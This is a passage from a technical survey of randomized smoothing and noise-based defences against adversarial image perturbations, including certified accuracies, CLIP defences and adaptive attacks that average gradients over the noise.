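The zeros arise because even a unanimous vote among 10,000 copies can guarantee a radius of only about 3.2σ. No single noise level is best at every radius, so Sun and colleagues use one smoothed network to choose σ for each picture and another to classify the picture with that σ. The guarantee holds up to the smaller of the two networks' radii. The method reached 70.5% at radius 0, 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2.0, and took about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

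### Limits on changes to every pixel

The certified radius is an ℓ2 length, while many attacks have an ℓ∞ budget. A perturbation that changes each of an image's d values by ε has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so a certified radius of R guarantees protection only up to ε = R/√d. For R = 1.16, this is about 5/255 on CIFAR-10 but less than 1/255 on ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) nevertheless describes this conversion as a way to get state-of-the-art certified accuracy for ℓ∞ budgets.

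Other kinds of noise are unlikely to do much better. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise distribution that gives ℓ∞ protection for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least about ε√d in nearly every pixel, for a given gap between the top two classes, and concludes that the noise eventually overwhelms the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that, among distributions with independent noise in each pixel, Gaussian noise gives a guarantee that scales essentially as well with d as any other.

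Higher resolution can partly compensate for this because larger pictures tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 picture produces a 56 by 56 picture with noise a quarter as strong. If the extra pixels contained no new detail, the larger picture would tolerate four times the σ, which would offset the fourfold increase in √d. But real pictures contain finer detail at higher resolution, so a classifier that relies on that detail would benefit less.

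### Recent certified accuracies

Smoothing can use any base classifier, but an ordinary network handles heavy noise badly, so its votes split between classes. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier with noise augmentation. A later approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

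The denoised pictures can differ from real ones in ways that mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes the denoised picture especially misleading, and train the classifier on the resulting pictures. The table compares their certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, with the 2019 results.

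| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The newer results come from only 100 pictures, so sampling error alone could shift them by up to about ten points, but the improvement is still large. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 67% to 79% for the classifiers with the best results at radius 0.5. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

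Certified accuracy remains well below accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the best method in the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 63.4%, while the best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's survey reaches 87.28% under attack. The true gap may be smaller, because a better attack could lower the second figure and the smoothed classifier may be right on more pictures than the theorem can guarantee. The networks also differ in design.

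### A single noisy answer

A classifier can also add noise once and give the resulting label without a vote. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of s can then lower average accuracy by at most

2Φ(s/(2σ)) − 1

With s = σ = 0.5, accuracy can fall by at most 38 percentage points. Pinot and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 accuracy above 82% on unaltered pictures and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% for perturbations of length 0.5. The guarantee is useless when the perturbation is much longer than σ. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows CIFAR-10 perturbations of length 1.74, and with σ = 0.1 the formula allows accuracy to fall by almost 100 points.

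Many defences add noise at test time and are supported only by experiments. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) computed perturbations that reduced undefended networks to 0% accuracy, then added noise to the perturbed pictures. With a well-chosen noise level, accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Compressing the pictures or reducing their number of colours worked about as well, and the size of the distortion mattered more than its type.

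The attacker searched for these perturbations without accounting for the defence. Many of them push the picture only just past the decision boundary, so fresh noise can easily move it back. An attacker can prevent this by using a larger perturbation or by including the noise in the search.

### Weak and strong noise in vision-language models

Similar defences have become popular for CLIP, because adversarially training such large models takes a lot of computation. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured how far adding noise to a picture moves its embedding. They compared unaltered pictures from eight datasets with adversarial ones from a 100-step search at a budget of 4/255.

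Weak noise moved the embeddings of adversarial pictures slightly less than those of unaltered ones, but strong noise moved them much more. Uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and random changes to colour and geometry all produced this reversal. Malik and colleagues suggest that the search for an adversarial perturbation pushes an embedding into a small, isolated region, and that weak noise leaves it there while strong noise moves it back towards the embeddings of ordinary pictures. In CLIP models with adversarial training, the difference between the two kinds of picture largely disappeared.

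The undefended model labelled 76.1% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 0.01% of adversarial ones. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every picture raised accuracy on adversarial pictures to 60.5%, while noise no larger than the adversarial perturbation had almost no effect. Strong noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, so Malik and colleagues apply a defence only when the embedding moves by more than a set threshold. This leaves about 90% of unaltered pictures alone.

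*Beyond False Stability* therefore shows how to recognise perturbations made for an undefended model. It doesn't show that the defence withstands an attacker who knows about it, because the researchers computed their perturbations on CLIP alone. They consider this realistic, since attackers may have only the public model. *FPT-Noise* (2025) also assumes that attackers don't know about the defence. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses the difference in movement under weak and strong noise to decide how much to correct each picture. It also reports that existing defences get much worse as attacks grow stronger.

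### Searches that average over the noise

An attacker who knows the noise distribution can't predict the next noise sample but can search for a perturbation that works for most samples. This search requires the gradient of the average loss over the noise. A gradient computed with a single noise sample is a poor estimate of that gradient, and a search that follows such estimates may fail to find damaging perturbations that exist, making the defence look stronger than it is.

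The remedy is to average the gradients from K independent noise samples at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) explains that the mean squared error of this average is V/K, where V is the average squared distance of a single-sample gradient from μ, the gradient of the average loss. If V is 100 times ‖μ‖², a single gradient has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with μ. Averaging 100 samples raises the similarity to about 0.7, and averaging 1,000 raises it to about 0.95.

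Dziedzic and Krishnan found that attackers can succeed without knowing which type of noise a defence uses. Perturbations computed against Laplace noise lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.5% to 23.8% when the defence used Gaussian noise. That search took only one step that accounted for the noise, and with unlimited steps accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that such defences offer almost no robustness to informed attackers unless the network has also trained with the noise. A network trained with noise in every layer did better. A search that averaged over ten samples lowered its accuracy by only about 10% compared with the standard search.

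The clearest recent example is *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), a defence for CLIP. *ATAC* corrects a picture's embedding by comparing it with the embeddings of flipped and rotated copies. Averaged over 13 datasets, its accuracy was 80.9% on adversarial pictures but only 60.2% on unaltered ones. Its true adversarial accuracy can't be higher than 60.2%, because an attacker is free to leave a picture unaltered, so the attack's search evidently missed many errors. Su and Balogh explain that the search left a trace pointing away from the correct label, which the defence could reverse.

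They then designed searches that included the whole defence and averaged over its transformations. On six datasets, the accuracy of their defence fell from 76.7% to 7.2%. The accuracy of an earlier defence, which uses weak noise to decide when to correct a picture, fell from 16.5% to 1.3% under a search adapted to that defence.

Some randomized defences have so far done better against attacks that average over the noise. Ye and colleagues started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that was 47.0% accurate under attack at 8/255. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 at test time lowered this to 39.0%. They then inserted small trainable parts into the network, trained them with noise, and added a smoothing filter. Accuracy under such averaging attacks rose to 76.1%, slightly above the 75.28% of the best network in Bunzel's survey.

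In this network, gradients from different noise samples are nearly at right angles, so a search needs many samples to find their common direction. Without the filter, accuracy fell as the attack averaged over more samples. Accuracy was higher with the filter at every number of samples tested, and the defence also did well against attacks that don't use gradients. But the formula by Pinot and colleagues gives no useful guarantee for so little noise at this budget, so a search with more samples could still find many more errors.
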